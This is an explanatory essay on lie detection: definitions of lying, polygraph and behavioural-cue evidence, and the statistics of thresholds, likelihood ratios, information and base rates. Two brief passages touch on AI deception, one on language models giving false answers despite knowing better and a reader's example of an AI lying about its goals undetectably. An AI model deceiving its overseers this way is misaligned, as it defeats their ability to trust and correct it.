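# Detecting lies by indirect signals, and how far such tests can be trusted

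## What a lie is and what an indirect test can measure

A lie test is a procedure for judging whether a speaker believes what they have said. Most such tests are indirect, meaning that the tester looks at something about the speaker other than the claim itself, such as a change in heart rate, a hesitation, a missing detail or the answer to a later question. If a detective asks a suspect whether he took some money, an innocent suspect will say "no", and so will a guilty one who wants to stay out of prison, so the detective learns nothing from the answer. The detective needs a signal, which is something observable about the subject (the person under test), other than the claim, that tends to differ between liars and honest people.

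The communication researcher Timothy Levine staged a situation close to this one in a laboratory, which Graham describes in *Deception detection research*, a review for philosophers. Students played a trivia game for cash, each with a partner who was secretly working for Levine. The experimenter left the room on a pretext, and the partner suggested looking up the answers. Of 126 students, 96 did not cheat, and all 96 said so afterwards. Of the 30 who cheated, 18 denied it. So 114 students gave the same denial, and 96 of them were telling the truth. A denial was slightly informative, but only because the other 12 cheaters confessed. Of the students who denied cheating, 16 percent had cheated, compared with 24 percent of all the students. If every cheater had denied it, both figures would have been 24 percent.

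### What counts as a lie

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the most widely accepted one, which has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false, as long as the speaker believes it is.

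An honest mistake is not a lie. If George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and he believes it, he has not lied even if there are no weapons. A lie can also turn out to be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, Fascist guards ask a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins, so he tells the guards that Gris is in the cemetery. By chance Gris has moved there, and the guards catch him. On the standard definition Ibbieta still lied, because he said something he believed was false.

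The other is misleading someone with a true statement, which philosophers call paltering. John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she also went on a date with him the night before. Mary is trying to deceive John, but she believes what she said, so even a test that could read her beliefs perfectly would not flag her answer as a lie. To catch her, John would have to ask a question she could not answer with a misleading truth, such as whether she saw Valentino last night.

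The disputed condition is the fourth, the intention to deceive. A witness might give false testimony because he fears the defendant's associates, even though the evidence is overwhelming and he neither expects nor wants anyone in court to believe him. Several philosophers hold that he is still lying, and that the definition should drop the intention or replace it with something else, such as a guarantee that the statement is true. Others reply that such "bald-faced lies" are not really lies. *Don't be deceived* (2023) points out that this reply makes it hard to explain why these statements strike us as lies at all. The dispute has some bearing on testing, because a test that depends on the liar's fear of being disbelieved may detect little in a witness who does not care whether anyone believes him.

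Most of the rival definitions of lying share a core that is enough for a tester's purposes, namely that a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false. However, some of the philosophers whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys would also call it a lie when someone flatly asserts something that they think is only probably false or have no view on. A tester who sorts answers into lies and honest answers has to decide where such assertions belong.

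### From fact to belief to behaviour

Several steps lie between the event under investigation and what a tester can measure. The suspect has a belief about a fact, such as whether he took the money. Speaking against that belief may put him in a particular mental state, perhaps fear of being caught or the strain of keeping a story straight. That state may change how he sweats, breathes or talks, and the tester converts the change into a score. The tester then has to reason backwards from the score, and can at most infer what the suspect believes. In Sartre's story, a flawless lie detector would have shown the guards that Ibbieta was lying, and they would not have searched the cemetery, where the man they wanted was hiding.

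Telling a lie can also make the liar more likely to believe it. Polage (2017), in *The Effect of Telling Lies on Belief in the Truth*, asked participants to convince researchers that certain events had happened to them when they had not. Telling such a lie raised participants' own belief in the event more than only planning the lie did. A suspect who has already told his false story may therefore believe it a little more by the time he is tested.

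Vague questions cause a different problem. People may believe they are lying when their answers are factually true, or that they are telling the truth when their answers are false, as the US National Research Council notes in its review of the polygraph evidence, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood pressure during questioning, and government agencies use it to screen staff. A typical screening question is whether the employee has ever given classified information to an unauthorized person. One employee may react because she remembers carrying a badly wrapped report outside a secure area for a minute, while another with the same memory may think nothing of it.

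The link between belief and mental state is even weaker. Early researchers took the relevant state to be fear, and the American psychologist William Marston reported in 1917 that blood pressure rose when people lied. Vrij, Hartwig and Granhag, in *Reading Lies* (2019), object that emotion-based theories never specify which emotions a liar should feel, or when, and never explain why an honest person in the same situation would not feel them too. A liar may not feel guilty either, because people readily excuse their own lies even though they condemn lies told to them. Newer theories focus on mental effort instead, because a liar has to invent plausible detail and avoid contradicting what the listener may already know. Vrij and his co-authors favour this approach, but they add that the extra effort may not show clearly unless the interviewer uses special techniques to bring it out.

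The same states occur in people who are telling the truth. An innocent weapons scientist may well react more strongly to "Have you committed espionage?" than to a question about petty theft, because espionage is a worse accusation. Someone who has been falsely accused before may react to a new accusation, and a witness may react to the memory of a violent crime. Mary, who paltered but told no lie, might well be as nervous as someone who lied. A lie about something trivial, on the other hand, may produce almost no reaction.

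Finally, people differ in how their bodies react. The National Research Council found that bodily measures are often only weakly correlated, though they should rise and fall together if they all reflected one state of arousal. In some tasks, heart rate and the skin's electrical conductance even move in opposite directions. Many things raise skin conductance, so a rise alone is weak evidence of any particular cause. For these reasons, polygraph examiners compare a subject's reactions to different questions, rather than one person's reactions with another's.

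### Working without a Pinocchio's nose

The National Research Council concluded that "there is no unique physiological response that indicates deception." The same holds for speech and manner. Vrij, Granhag and Porter write in *Pitfalls and Opportunities in Nonverbal and Verbal Lie Detection* that, unlike Pinocchio, people who lie usually give no telltale sign of it.

Vrij and colleagues summarize a 2003 analysis by the psychologist Bella DePaulo and others that pooled 116 studies of how liars behave. Of the 50 cues that appeared in at least six studies, 14 differed on average between liars and truth tellers. The differences were mostly small. The average gap was 0.25 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average) for cues with a nonverbal element, such as tone of voice, and 0.30 for verbal cues. Graham compares the cues with height. Men are taller than women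 on average, yet nobody could safely infer that the taller of two people is a man, and the known cues are much weaker evidence of lying than height is of sex.

Every indirect test relies on a difference in probabilities. A signal is useful if it appears more often, or more strongly, when people lie than when they are honest, even though it appears in both cases. The likelihood ratio and mutual information are two ways to measure how informative this difference is. Some results will be wrong because some honest people will show the signal and some liars will not.

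### Counting the mistakes

Two numbers describe how often a test errs. Sensitivity is the share of lies that the test flags as lies. The false positive rate is the share of honest answers that it flags as lies. Neither number is enough to judge a test on its own, because a test that flagged every answer would have perfect sensitivity but a false positive rate of 100%.

Most tests produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a lie. Lowering the threshold catches more lies but also accuses more honest people. The National Research Council illustrated this with one hypothetical test at three thresholds. Its figures give the following average results for 100 lies and 100 honest answers.

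| Threshold | Lies flagged (of 100) | Honest answers flagged (of 100) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High ("friendly") | 50 | 12 | 0.69 |
| Middle ("balanced") | 72.5 | 27.5 | 0.725 |
| Low ("suspicious") | 88 | 50 | 0.69 |

All three rows describe the same test. Suppose that the scores for honest answers form a bell curve, and that the scores for lies form another of the same width, centred 1.19 standard deviations higher. If the tester puts the threshold at the centre of the upper curve, half of the lies and 12 percent of the honest answers exceed it. If the threshold is at the centre of the lower curve, 88 percent of the lies and half of the honest answers exceed it. The middle row puts the threshold halfway between the two centres. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. To reduce both, the tester needs a signal that moves the curves further apart.

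The thresholds people use can vary widely. The National Research Council describes a 1981 study in which six experienced interpreters read the same polygraph charts, from 15 guilty and 15 innocent subjects in a mock crime, and rated their confidence in each subject's guilt on an eight-category scale. If verdicts had been based on a single cutoff on that scale, the most cautious interpreter would have wrongly accused 27 percent of the innocent subjects and the least cautious 76 percent.

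To compare tests without choosing a threshold, researchers plot sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. This plot is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which comes from a theory first developed for radar and sonar. The area under the curve is the AUROC, called the accuracy index in polygraph reports. It is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The test in the table has an AUROC of 0.8.

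For two bell curves of equal width, AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where d is the distance between their centres in standard deviations and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that falls below x. The √2 appears because the difference between two independent scores varies more than either score does. The formula shows how weak the behavioural cues are. At the average nonverbal gap of 0.25, a single cue would have an AUROC of about 0.57. Even the largest gap in the 2003 analysis, 0.55, would give only about 0.65.

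However, a test in use needs a threshold, and the AUROC does not show how the test performs at that threshold. In the table, an honest person has a 12 percent chance of being falsely accused at one threshold and a 50 percent chance at another, though the AUROC is 0.8 in both cases. Balanced accuracy measures performance at a single threshold by averaging the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. For the first row, it is (0.50 + 0.88)/2 = 0.69. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure too.

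Many reports give percent correct instead, which is easier to understand but can be inflated more easily. If one person in a thousand is lying, a tester who clears everybody is right 99.9 percent of the time but catches no one, and has a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Examiners can also raise their percent correct by declaring the hard cases inconclusive and leaving them out of the count. The National Research Council reported that the share of tests without a verdict ranged from 0 to 50 percent in nine sets of results from US Defense Department screening studies.

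### The same problem in AI systems

These questions now arise for AI systems as well. A language model, the type of program behind chatbots, may give a false answer because its training left it with wrong information. It may also give a false answer while its internal activity contains the right one, and the text can be identical in both cases. A tester can't measure a model's pulse or sweat, but can ask it the same question thousands of times and record its internal activity as it answers. Researchers still dispute whether a model holds beliefs in the sense that the definition of a lie requires, but the arithmetic of thresholds and errors is the same for models as for people.

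## Finding a signal that differs between true and false statements

Suppose Anna tells a tester, Ben, that she spent last weekend in Whitby, a harbour town on the English coast. Ben was not there. To find a signal, he can write down both hypotheses, list what each would make more probable, drop whatever a liar could easily copy, hold other causes fixed, and try the remaining signals on people whose honesty he already knows. The figures in Anna's case are invented, but the calculations apply to any test.

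### From two hypotheses to a candidate signal

Ben has to consider two hypotheses. Either Anna was in Whitby and is describing what she remembers, or she was somewhere else, knows it, and has made the weekend up. If she hesitates before naming a restaurant, she may be trying to recall the name or inventing it.

*A Reputation Game Simulation* (2021) simulates software agents that exchange honest and dishonest messages. A "smart" agent estimates what the speaker believes and what the speaker wants the listener to believe, then checks which the message resembles more. If it checked only for resemblance to a lie, it would suspect every speaker whose honest opinion was also what they wanted the listener to believe.

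Next, Ben lists the consequences of each possibility. If Anna was in Whitby, she probably has a train ticket or a parking receipt, and she should know what the town was like on those two days. Small things will have gone wrong during the trip. If she made the weekend up, her account will probably rely on what everyone knows about Whitby, such as the ruined abbey on the cliff. Some evidence supports this pattern. *The Relationship between Complications, Common Knowledge Details and Self-handicapping Strategies and Veracity* (Vrij, Palena and colleagues, 2021) pooled experiments in which people gave true or false accounts of trips, memorable events or mock spy missions. Truth tellers mentioned 0.51 to 0.62 standard deviations more complications, such as missing a friend who was waiting at another entrance, while liars gave 0.40 to 0.46 standard deviations more common-knowledge details.

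Ben crosses off the abbey, because a consequence that a liar can copy in five minutes is of little use. But suppose repairs shut Whitby's swing bridge on Saturday, and only a notice on the quay announced it. The bridge joins the two halves of the town, so most visitors would have had to walk the long way round. A liar could perhaps find out about the closure, but would first have to think to look up the bridge.

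*Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* describes an experiment that put liars in this position. Truth tellers carried out innocent activities, while liars only claimed to have done so, although they could ask the experimenter for information before each interview. The accuracy of their answers about the activities separated the liars from the truth tellers perfectly. The researchers had expected only moderate success. They had also expected liars to do especially badly on peripheral details, but this did not happen. However, the researchers knew the right answers because they had set up the activities, whereas a detective would have to discover them.

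Anna could also fail the bridge question because she has a poor memory. Ben can check for this by asking similar questions about another weekend, such as the previous one, which her colleagues know she spent in York. If she is vague about both weekends, her vagueness about Whitby is weak evidence that she is lying. If she is precise about York and vague about Whitby, a generally poor memory doesn't explain the difference. The two weekends have to be comparable, since anyone would remember less about a weekend a year ago.

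Finally, Ben tries his questions on known cases, some of them people who were certainly in Whitby that weekend and others he asks to pretend they were. He should test each question on different people from those who led him to choose it. If he tried 100 worthless cues on one group, about five would pass a conventional 5 percent significance test by luck. The National Research Council warns that a rule usually looks better, perhaps much better, on the data that produced it than on future cases. It estimates that the gap becomes negligible only when there are at least ten known cases for every candidate variable.

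In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (2023), Verschuere, Lin and colleagues asked people to rate true and false written alibis. As a precaution, they set the threshold for calling an alibi a lie on one study's data and applied it to another's. Ratings of how detailed or how checkable the alibis were classified 65 to 70 percent of them correctly. When participants judged deception directly, using any cue they liked, the figure was 50 to 52 percent.

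### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly one observed signal favours a lie over honesty:

LR(s) = P(s | lie) / P(s | honest)

P(s | lie) is the probability of observing signal s if the subject is lying, and P(s | honest) is its probability if the subject is honest. A ratio P(s | lie) / P(s | honest) above 1 is evidence of a lie, a ratio below 1 is evidence of honesty, and a ratio of 1 is evidence of neither.

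Suppose Ben's trials show that 80 percent of real visitors mention the shut bridge when he asks how they crossed the harbour on Saturday, and that 10 percent of pretenders do. If Anna mentions it, the ratio is 0.10/0.80, or 1/8, so her answer is eight times as probable from an honest visitor as from a liar. If she doesn't, the ratio is 0.90/0.20, so her answer is 4.5 times as probable from a liar. Leaving out the bridge is weaker evidence of lying than mentioning it is of honesty, because one honest visitor in five never went near the bridge or forgot about it.

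Ben multiplies his initial odds of a lie by the ratio. If he thought a lie and the truth equally likely, a failure on the bridge question raises the odds of a lie to 4.5 to 1, or a probability of 82 percent. A different base rate (the share of liars among the people he tests) would give a different probability for the same answer.

Unaided human judgment has a much weaker ratio. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 judges, who correctly classified 47 percent of lies and 61 percent of truths, so they mistook 39 percent of truths for lies. A judge's verdict of "lie" therefore has a ratio of 0.47/0.39, or about 1.2, which would raise the probability that Ben is lying from 50 percent to about 55 percent.

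### Mutual information

A likelihood ratio describes one answer after Ben has heard it. Before he asks, he wants to know how much he can expect to learn on average over all the possible answers. Mutual information measures this:

I(V; S) = Σ P(v) P(s | v) log₂ [P(s | v) / P(s)]

V is the subject's status, either "lie" or "honest", and S is the signal. The sum runs over both statuses and every possible signal, and P(s) is the overall probability of signal s. The result is in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Ben also has one bit of uncertainty about Anna if he thinks she is equally likely to be lying or telling the truth.

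As long as both statuses are possible, mutual information is zero exactly when liars and honest people produce every signal with the same probabilities. If they do, P(s | v) equals P(s) for every signal and status, so every logarithm is log₂ 1 = 0. Conversely, the sum for each group is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far that group's distribution of signals is from the overall distribution. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The total can therefore be zero only if both groups match the overall distribution, and so match each other.

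In *What is Evidence?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an essayist and AI researcher, describes a machine that beeps for both winning and losing lottery numbers, so the beep carries no information about which numbers win. A signal can be informative, however, even if its average is the same for true and false statements. If liars paused either very briefly or for a very long time, and honest people always paused for a middling time, the average pause could be the same in both groups, but the length of a pause would still reveal a good deal about whether someone was lying.

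Mutual information also shows how little a slightly better than chance test provides. With equal numbers of lies and truths, and the same accuracy p on both, the formula reduces to

I = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A test that is 54 percent accurate gives 1 − 0.480 − 0.515, or about 0.005 bits of information per answer. At 70 percent accuracy, it gives 1 − 0.360 − 0.521, or about 0.12 bits. The 70 percent test is five times as far above guessing (20 points against 4) but gives about 25 times as much information, because near the guessing level information grows roughly with the square of the margin. Real tests rarely err equally often on true and false statements, but this hardly matters here, since the unequal rates that Bond and DePaulo found also average 54 percent and also give about 0.005 bits.

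### Choosing the question with the highest expected information

Ben can now compare questions before asking any. The expected information gain of a question q is

IG(q) = H(V) − Σ P(a) H(V | a)

where the sum runs over the possible answers a. H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits, which for two possibilities with probabilities p and 1 − p is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). The gain is the uncertainty before the question minus the average uncertainty after it, and it equals the mutual information between the answer and the subject's status. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026), which applies the formula to follow-up questions from an AI agent, traces it to the statistician Dennis Lindley's measure of the information in an experiment.

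Suppose Ben has a friend in Whitby who can tell him the right answers, and that he starts at even odds.

| Question | Honest visitors correct | Liars correct | LR if correct | LR if wrong | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the ruin on the cliff? | 98% | 90% | 0.92 | 5.0 | 0.02 |
| What was the weather on Saturday afternoon? | 90% | 60% | 0.67 | 4.0 | 0.09 |
| How did you cross the harbour on Saturday? | 80% | 10% | 0.125 | 4.5 | 0.40 |
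| Which boat was moored by the fish market? | 15% | 1% | 0.07 | 1.2 | 0.06 |

The bridge question is the best by a wide margin. A correct answer, which Ben expects 45 percent of the time, would lower the probability of a lie to 11 percent and his uncertainty to 0.50 bits. A wrong answer would raise the probability to 82 percent and leave 0.68 bits of uncertainty. The weighted average is 0.60 bits, so Ben expects the question to reduce his uncertainty by 0.40 bits from the initial 1 bit.

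A question can be a poor choice even if one of its answers would be strong evidence, because few people may give that answer. Of the answers in the table, failing to name the abbey would be the strongest sign of lying, but only 6 percent of people would fail. Naming the boat would be the strongest sign of honesty, but hardly any honest visitor could do it, so Ben would usually hear a wrong answer and learn almost nothing.

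After the bridge question, Ben recalculates the gains for the remaining questions and picks the question with the highest gain. This one-step method is not always optimal. For example, asking whether Anna came by train may reveal nothing about her honesty, but the answer determines whether it is worth asking about Saturday's cancelled trains. *Project Hermes* (2026), a proposal for checking health predictions from wearable devices by questioning the wearer, compared the one-step method with planning three steps ahead. On synthetic data, the one-step method achieved 94 percent of the information gain of three-step planning and took one or two seconds instead of more than 30.

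### Why a signal cannot reveal more than the speaker believes

All of these signals pass through what Anna believes. Let F be the fact (where Anna was), B her belief about it, and S a signal such as her answer or her heart rate. If the fact can influence the signal only by way of her belief, the data processing inequality applies:

I(F; S) ≤ I(F; B)

The signal S cannot carry more information about the fact F than the belief B does. The information B and S together carry about F is I(F; B) plus whatever S adds once B is known. S adds nothing, because it depends on F only through B. The same total also equals I(F; S) plus whatever B adds once S is known, which cannot be negative. So I(F; S) can't exceed I(F; B).

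It therefore matters how well honest people know where they have been. In *The Fallacy of an Airtight Alibi*, Laliberte, Yim and colleagues (2021) had 51 adults carry a phone app for a month that logged their location, movement and surroundings every ten minutes. A week later, the researchers asked them which of four places they had been in at particular times. The participants were wrong 36 percent of the time. Identifying one of four equally likely places takes 2 bits of information. If the errors were spread evenly over the three wrong places, an answer gave about 0.49 bits about where the participant had been. Reading the chosen answer directly from the participant's brain would give no more information than that.

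Such errors can have serious consequences. *Do You Know What You Did Last Summer?*, from the University of Melbourne, describes the case of Ronald Cotton, who told police where he had been on the right day of the week, but in the wrong week. Nobody could corroborate his alibi, and the victim had also misidentified him. DNA evidence established his innocence nearly a decade later. A perfect lie detector would have revealed only what Cotton mistakenly believed, as with Ibbieta in Sartre's story.

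The limit does not apply to evidence that is independent of the speaker's beliefs. For example, the location record of Anna's phone depends on where the phone went, regardless of what she remembers. If Ben wants to know where Anna was, rather than whether she is lying, the record may be more useful than any test of Anna herself.

The same inequality applies after the measurement: a score can contain no more information about whether a statement is a lie than the recording it came from, and a verdict no more than the score. With equal numbers of lies and truths, the score from the hypothetical test in the earlier table of thresholds, which has an AUROC of 0.8, carries about 0.22 bits. If the tester uses the middle threshold and reports only "lie" or "honest", about 0.15 bits remain. Better analysis can recover information lost in the verdict, but not information the sensors never recorded.

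### Combining several signals

Since one question rarely settles the matter, Ben will want to combine several. If the signals are independent among liars and also independent among honest people, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the logarithms add:

log LR(s₁, …, sₙ) = log LR(s₁) + … + log LR(sₙ)

Suppose Anna fails both the bridge question (ratio 4.5) and the weather question (ratio 4). Multiplying the ratios gives 18, which is the same as adding their base-2 logarithms, 2.17 and 2, to get 4.17. If the probability of a lie was 50 percent before the test, it rises to 95 percent.

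Agencies that screen staff could use cruder rules, which the National Research Council borrows from medicine. If Ben flagged anyone who failed either question, he would catch 94 percent of liars but also flag 28 percent of honest visitors. If he flagged only people who failed both, he would flag just 2 percent of honest visitors but catch only 36 percent of liars. Neither rule accounts for how much evidence each answer provides. Adding the logarithms does, and it lets Ben set his threshold wherever he likes.

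The addition gives the wrong total when signals overlap. Suppose Ben asks about the weather and then asks whether Anna needed an umbrella. A liar will pass both questions if she looked up the weather and fail both if she didn't. If the umbrella answer follows from the weather answer, two failures still have a ratio of 4. If Ben multiplied the two ratios, he would get 16 and put the probability that Anna was lying at 94 percent, when the evidence supports 80 percent. For overlapping signals, the correct multiplier for s₂ is P(s₂ | s₁, lie) / P(s₂ | s₁, honest), which is 1 for the umbrella answer.

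Even mild overlap matters when the cues are weak. Verschuere and colleagues cite an analysis of 88 behavioural cues in which the median gap between liars and truth tellers was 0.10 standard deviations, so that the two groups overlapped by 96 percent. Suppose n cues follow bell curves, each with a gap d in the same direction, and every pair has the same correlation ρ within each group. The best combination then has a gap of

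D = d √( n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) )

If the cues were uncorrelated, 88 of them with a gap of 0.10 each would give a combined gap of 0.94 and a respectable AUROC of about 0.75. With a correlation of 0.2 between cues, the combined gap would be 0.22 and the AUROC about 0.56. Adding more cues would hardly help, because the combined gap can never exceed d/√ρ, where d is the gap for a single cue and ρ is the correlation between cues.

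Study results are consistent with considerable overlap between cues. Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, analysed 144 samples in which researchers had used 2 to 255 cues to predict lies statistically. The combined cues correlated 0.52 with lying, while the strongest single cue in each study averaged 0.43. Studies with more cues did not predict lies significantly better. Hartwig and Bond estimated that the combined correlation would drop to 0.42 on new statements, which corresponds to about 68 percent accuracy. Highly motivated lies, most of them told to cover up crimes, were no easier to detect than others, although critics of laboratory research argue that liars with more at stake are easier to catch.

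People who combine cues in their heads may be worse at telling true statements from false ones than they would be with one good cue. In two of their experiments, Verschuere and colleagues told some participants to judge only how detailed a statement was, and others to use several cues including detail. Those who judged detail alone were right 59 and 66 percent of the time, against 54 and 59 percent for those who used several cues. The cue has to be a good one, however. In another of the experiments, ratings of detail differed far more between true and false statements (by 1.73 standard deviations) than ratings of how much the speaker looked away (0.21).

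### Why repetition leaves some errors in place

Repeating a question averages out random slips, but not errors that stay constant for one person. Suppose Anna is honest but spent all of Saturday on one side of the harbour and never noticed that the bridge was shut. If Ben asks her about it ten times, he gets the same innocent wrong answer each time. If he treated the answers as independent and multiplied together ten factors of 4.5, he would get odds of about 3.4 million to 1 that she is lying.

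The formula for D also applies to repeated tests, with n as the number of repetitions and ρ as the share of the variation in scores that comes from fixed differences between people. If half of the variation were fixed in this way, unlimited repetition of the earlier test, whose gap is 1.19, would raise its AUROC from 0.8 to only 0.88. If all of the variation were random, ten repetitions would raise it to 0.996.

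The comparison with York can remove a fixed error. If Anna has a poor memory for places, it should lower her score for both weekends, so subtracting one score from the other cancels the effect. But subtraction also adds the random error of the York score, so with one question about each weekend, it helps only if fixed differences account for more than half of the variation in scores. It can't correct an error specific to Whitby, such as a low score because Anna never went near the bridge, so Ben needs a different question for that.

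### Connected truths and further lies

Ben might hope that some such question always exists. Yudkowsky gives a reason for thinking so in *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*. Facts are connected by cause and effect, so a false claim will conflict with some of the facts connected to it. A liar who wants to stay consistent has to lie about those facts too, and each new lie conflicts with further facts. People don't know all the connections, so they can't foresee everything they need to falsify. Yudkowsky imagines someone lying to a geologist about which beach a pebble came from. The geologist might see at once that it is the wrong kind of rock or not worn enough, though the liar had no idea that these things mattered. In another example, a man lies about having been on a business trip and says he can't discuss it because the negotiations are secret. His questioner offers to ring his boss to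 thank him, and the man has to lie again and say the boss is out of the office.

*The entropy of lies* (2018) studies a mathematical version of this, a game of twenty questions in which the player who answers may lie a limited number of times. Suppose the secret number is 30, and the player falsely answers "no" to "Is it below 50?" The questioner then asks whether it is below 75, below 62 and below 56, and the truthful answer is "yes" every time. An honest player would give such a long run of "yes" only if the number were 50 or very close to it, so the questioner has reason to recheck the first answer. A secret with a probability of one in a million takes about 20 questions to find without lies, and each permitted lie adds only about four. But the game limits the number of lies, and every question concerns the same number, while neither is true of Anna's conversation with Ben.

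Yudkowsky accepts that many lies are never discovered, and readers who replied to *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* described some that leave nothing to check. One reader's example was a lie about the motive for a past action, especially if the motive was vague to begin with and the lie is more plausible than the truth. If Anna says she went to Whitby for the sea air when she really went to avoid her sister, her train ticket would be consistent with either motive. Another reader imagined an AI system lying about its goals, and could see no way to expose the lie until the system acted on them. When liars and honest speakers leave the same traces, the mutual information between those traces and whether someone is lying is zero, however many questions the tester asks.

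A liar can also include only a few false facts. If Anna visited Whitby a month ago, she can describe that weekend and change only the date. Her restaurant, her walk and her complications would all be real, and Ben could catch her only with a detail specific to last weekend, such as the shut bridge.

The argument is also weak because honest people offer explanations too when a fact seems to contradict them. Suppose phone records place Anna's phone at her home in Leeds all weekend, and she says she forgot to take it with her. Perhaps 5 percent of honest travellers leave their phones at home, while 60 percent of people who invent a trip have a phone record that contradicts them. The record then has a likelihood ratio of 12. Her excuse has a ratio close to 1, because both honest people and liars in her position would give it. Ben should not count the excuse as a further sign of lying. He also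 should not let it cancel the record, because the 5 percent already allows for honest people who forgot their phones.

If the phone moved around Leeds on Saturday, an honest Anna can only guess why. Perhaps her flatmate borrowed it. If that guess is wrong, she has to offer another, and she will look like someone changing her story to fit the evidence. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* describes how innocent suspects may similarly arouse suspicion by correcting an alibi they had misremembered. Simon Dennis, one of the researchers behind the phone-tracking experiment, told the Association for Psychological Science that jurors tend to assume that a suspect who is wrong is lying. His team found that people often confused places they had visited at similar times, such as several bars in one evening. Before Ben treats a changed story as a sign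 of lying, he needs to know how often honest people change theirs when he questions them in the same way.

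## Turning a test result into a probability of lying

Ben started at even odds that Anna was lying, and every probability he calculated depended on that starting point. An agency that tests its own staff for spies should start at much longer odds. Bayes' rule in odds form combines the starting odds with the test result:

P(lie | s) / P(honest | s) = [P(lie) / P(honest)] × [P(s | lie) / P(s | honest)]

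The left side is the odds that the subject is lying once the tester has seen signal s. The first factor on the right is the odds before seeing the signal, and the second is the likelihood ratio. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, which gives P(lie | s) = P(lie) × P(s | lie) / P(s) and P(honest | s) = P(honest) × P(s | honest) / P(s). Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(s). Odds of a to b correspond to a probability of a/(a + b).

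### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council applied this reasoning to an imaginary agency that gives a polygraph test to 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. It assumed an AUROC of 0.90, higher than it expected of real polygraph tests. Before the test, the odds that an employee is a spy are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999.

At a sensitive threshold, 8 of the 10 spies fail the test, and so do 1,598 of the 9,990 loyal employees. A spy has an 80 percent chance of failing and a loyal employee a 16 percent chance, so the likelihood ratio is 5. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 999 by 5 gives odds of about 1 to 200, so only about 0.5 percent of the people who fail are spies. Failing makes an employee about five times as likely to be a spy as before, but the employee is still almost certainly loyal. The 80 percent chance that a spy fails is P(fail | spy), which people can confuse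 with P(spy | fail), the 0.5 percent chance that a person who fails is a spy.

At a strict threshold, 2 of the 10 spies and 39 other people fail, while the other 8 spies pass. The likelihood ratio rises to about 51 and the odds that someone who fails is a spy rise to about 1 to 20, so about 5 percent of those who fail are spies.

Passing the strict test only lowers the probability that someone is a spy from 0.1 percent to 0.08 percent, since 8 of the 9,959 people who pass are spies. Yet the National Research Council found a widespread belief among polygraph and counterintelligence officials that someone who passes is "cleared". Some agencies gave new staff the same access to secrets as everyone else once they had passed, before their background checks were complete.

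### Why no threshold avoids the trade-off

A stricter threshold raises the likelihood ratio of a failed test because the share of honest people who fail falls faster than the share of liars who fail. But it also catches fewer liars. If 1 in 1,000 people tested is a spy, the likelihood ratio would have to be 999 for spies to make up half of those who fail. If the scores of honest people and liars follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that strict would catch about 4 spies in every 1,000, so an agency with 10 spies would probably catch none.

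To catch 8 of the 10 spies while failing only 8 loyal employees, the agency would need a far better test, with an AUROC of about 0.998. Loyal employees outnumber spies 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more failed tests than there are spies.

### Setting the threshold by cost

Since every threshold produces errors, the choice between thresholds depends on how bad each error is. Let C(false alarm) be the cost of flagging an honest person and C(miss) the cost of clearing a liar. If the tester flags someone with score s, the expected cost is P(honest | s) × C(false alarm). If the tester clears them, it is P(lie | s) × C(miss). Flagging is the cheaper choice when

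LR(s) > [P(honest) / P(lie)] × [C(false alarm) / C(miss)]

The threshold should therefore be the score at which the two sides are equal. It should be higher when lies are rare and lower when missing a lie does serious harm. LR(s) is the ratio for one exact score, whereas the ratios of 5 and 51 describe everyone above a threshold.

Under the bell-curve assumption, LR(s) for the 10,000 employees is about 1.1 at the sensitive threshold and about 24 at the strict one. The sensitive threshold is therefore the right choice if missing a spy is about 900 times as bad as failing a loyal employee, and the strict threshold is the right choice if it is about 40 times as bad.

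The harm done by a false alarm and the harm done by a missed spy are both hard to estimate. A false alarm does less harm when the subject is a job applicant than an employee, because the agency would have to replace the employee's skills. The National Research Council considered the harm done by an undetected spy the hardest figure to estimate. It cites a study of 139 Americans charged with spying between 1940 and 1994, many of them junior people who needed money and naively tried to sell some secrets. Other spies have given away enormously valuable technology.

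For this reason, the Council advised against using a numerical cost-benefit analysis to decide on polygraph screening. Reasonable people disagree, for instance, about how much staff morale is worth compared with a slightly better chance of catching a spy. This is a good objection to calculating a single correct threshold, but an agency that runs the test has to use some threshold, and it can use the formula to work out what that threshold implies about the two costs.

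Agencies seem to have made this choice without noticing. The National Research Council found little awareness in US polygraph practice that examiners could trade false positives for false negatives. In one set of 8,784 US Defense Department screening tests, only 290 people, or 3 percent, reacted significantly or disclosed something substantive. A test with an AUROC of 0.8 that fails 3 percent of honest people catches only about a quarter of liars. The Central Intelligence Agency once had the opposite problem. Several hundred unresolved polygraph cases left officers effectively suspended, some for years.

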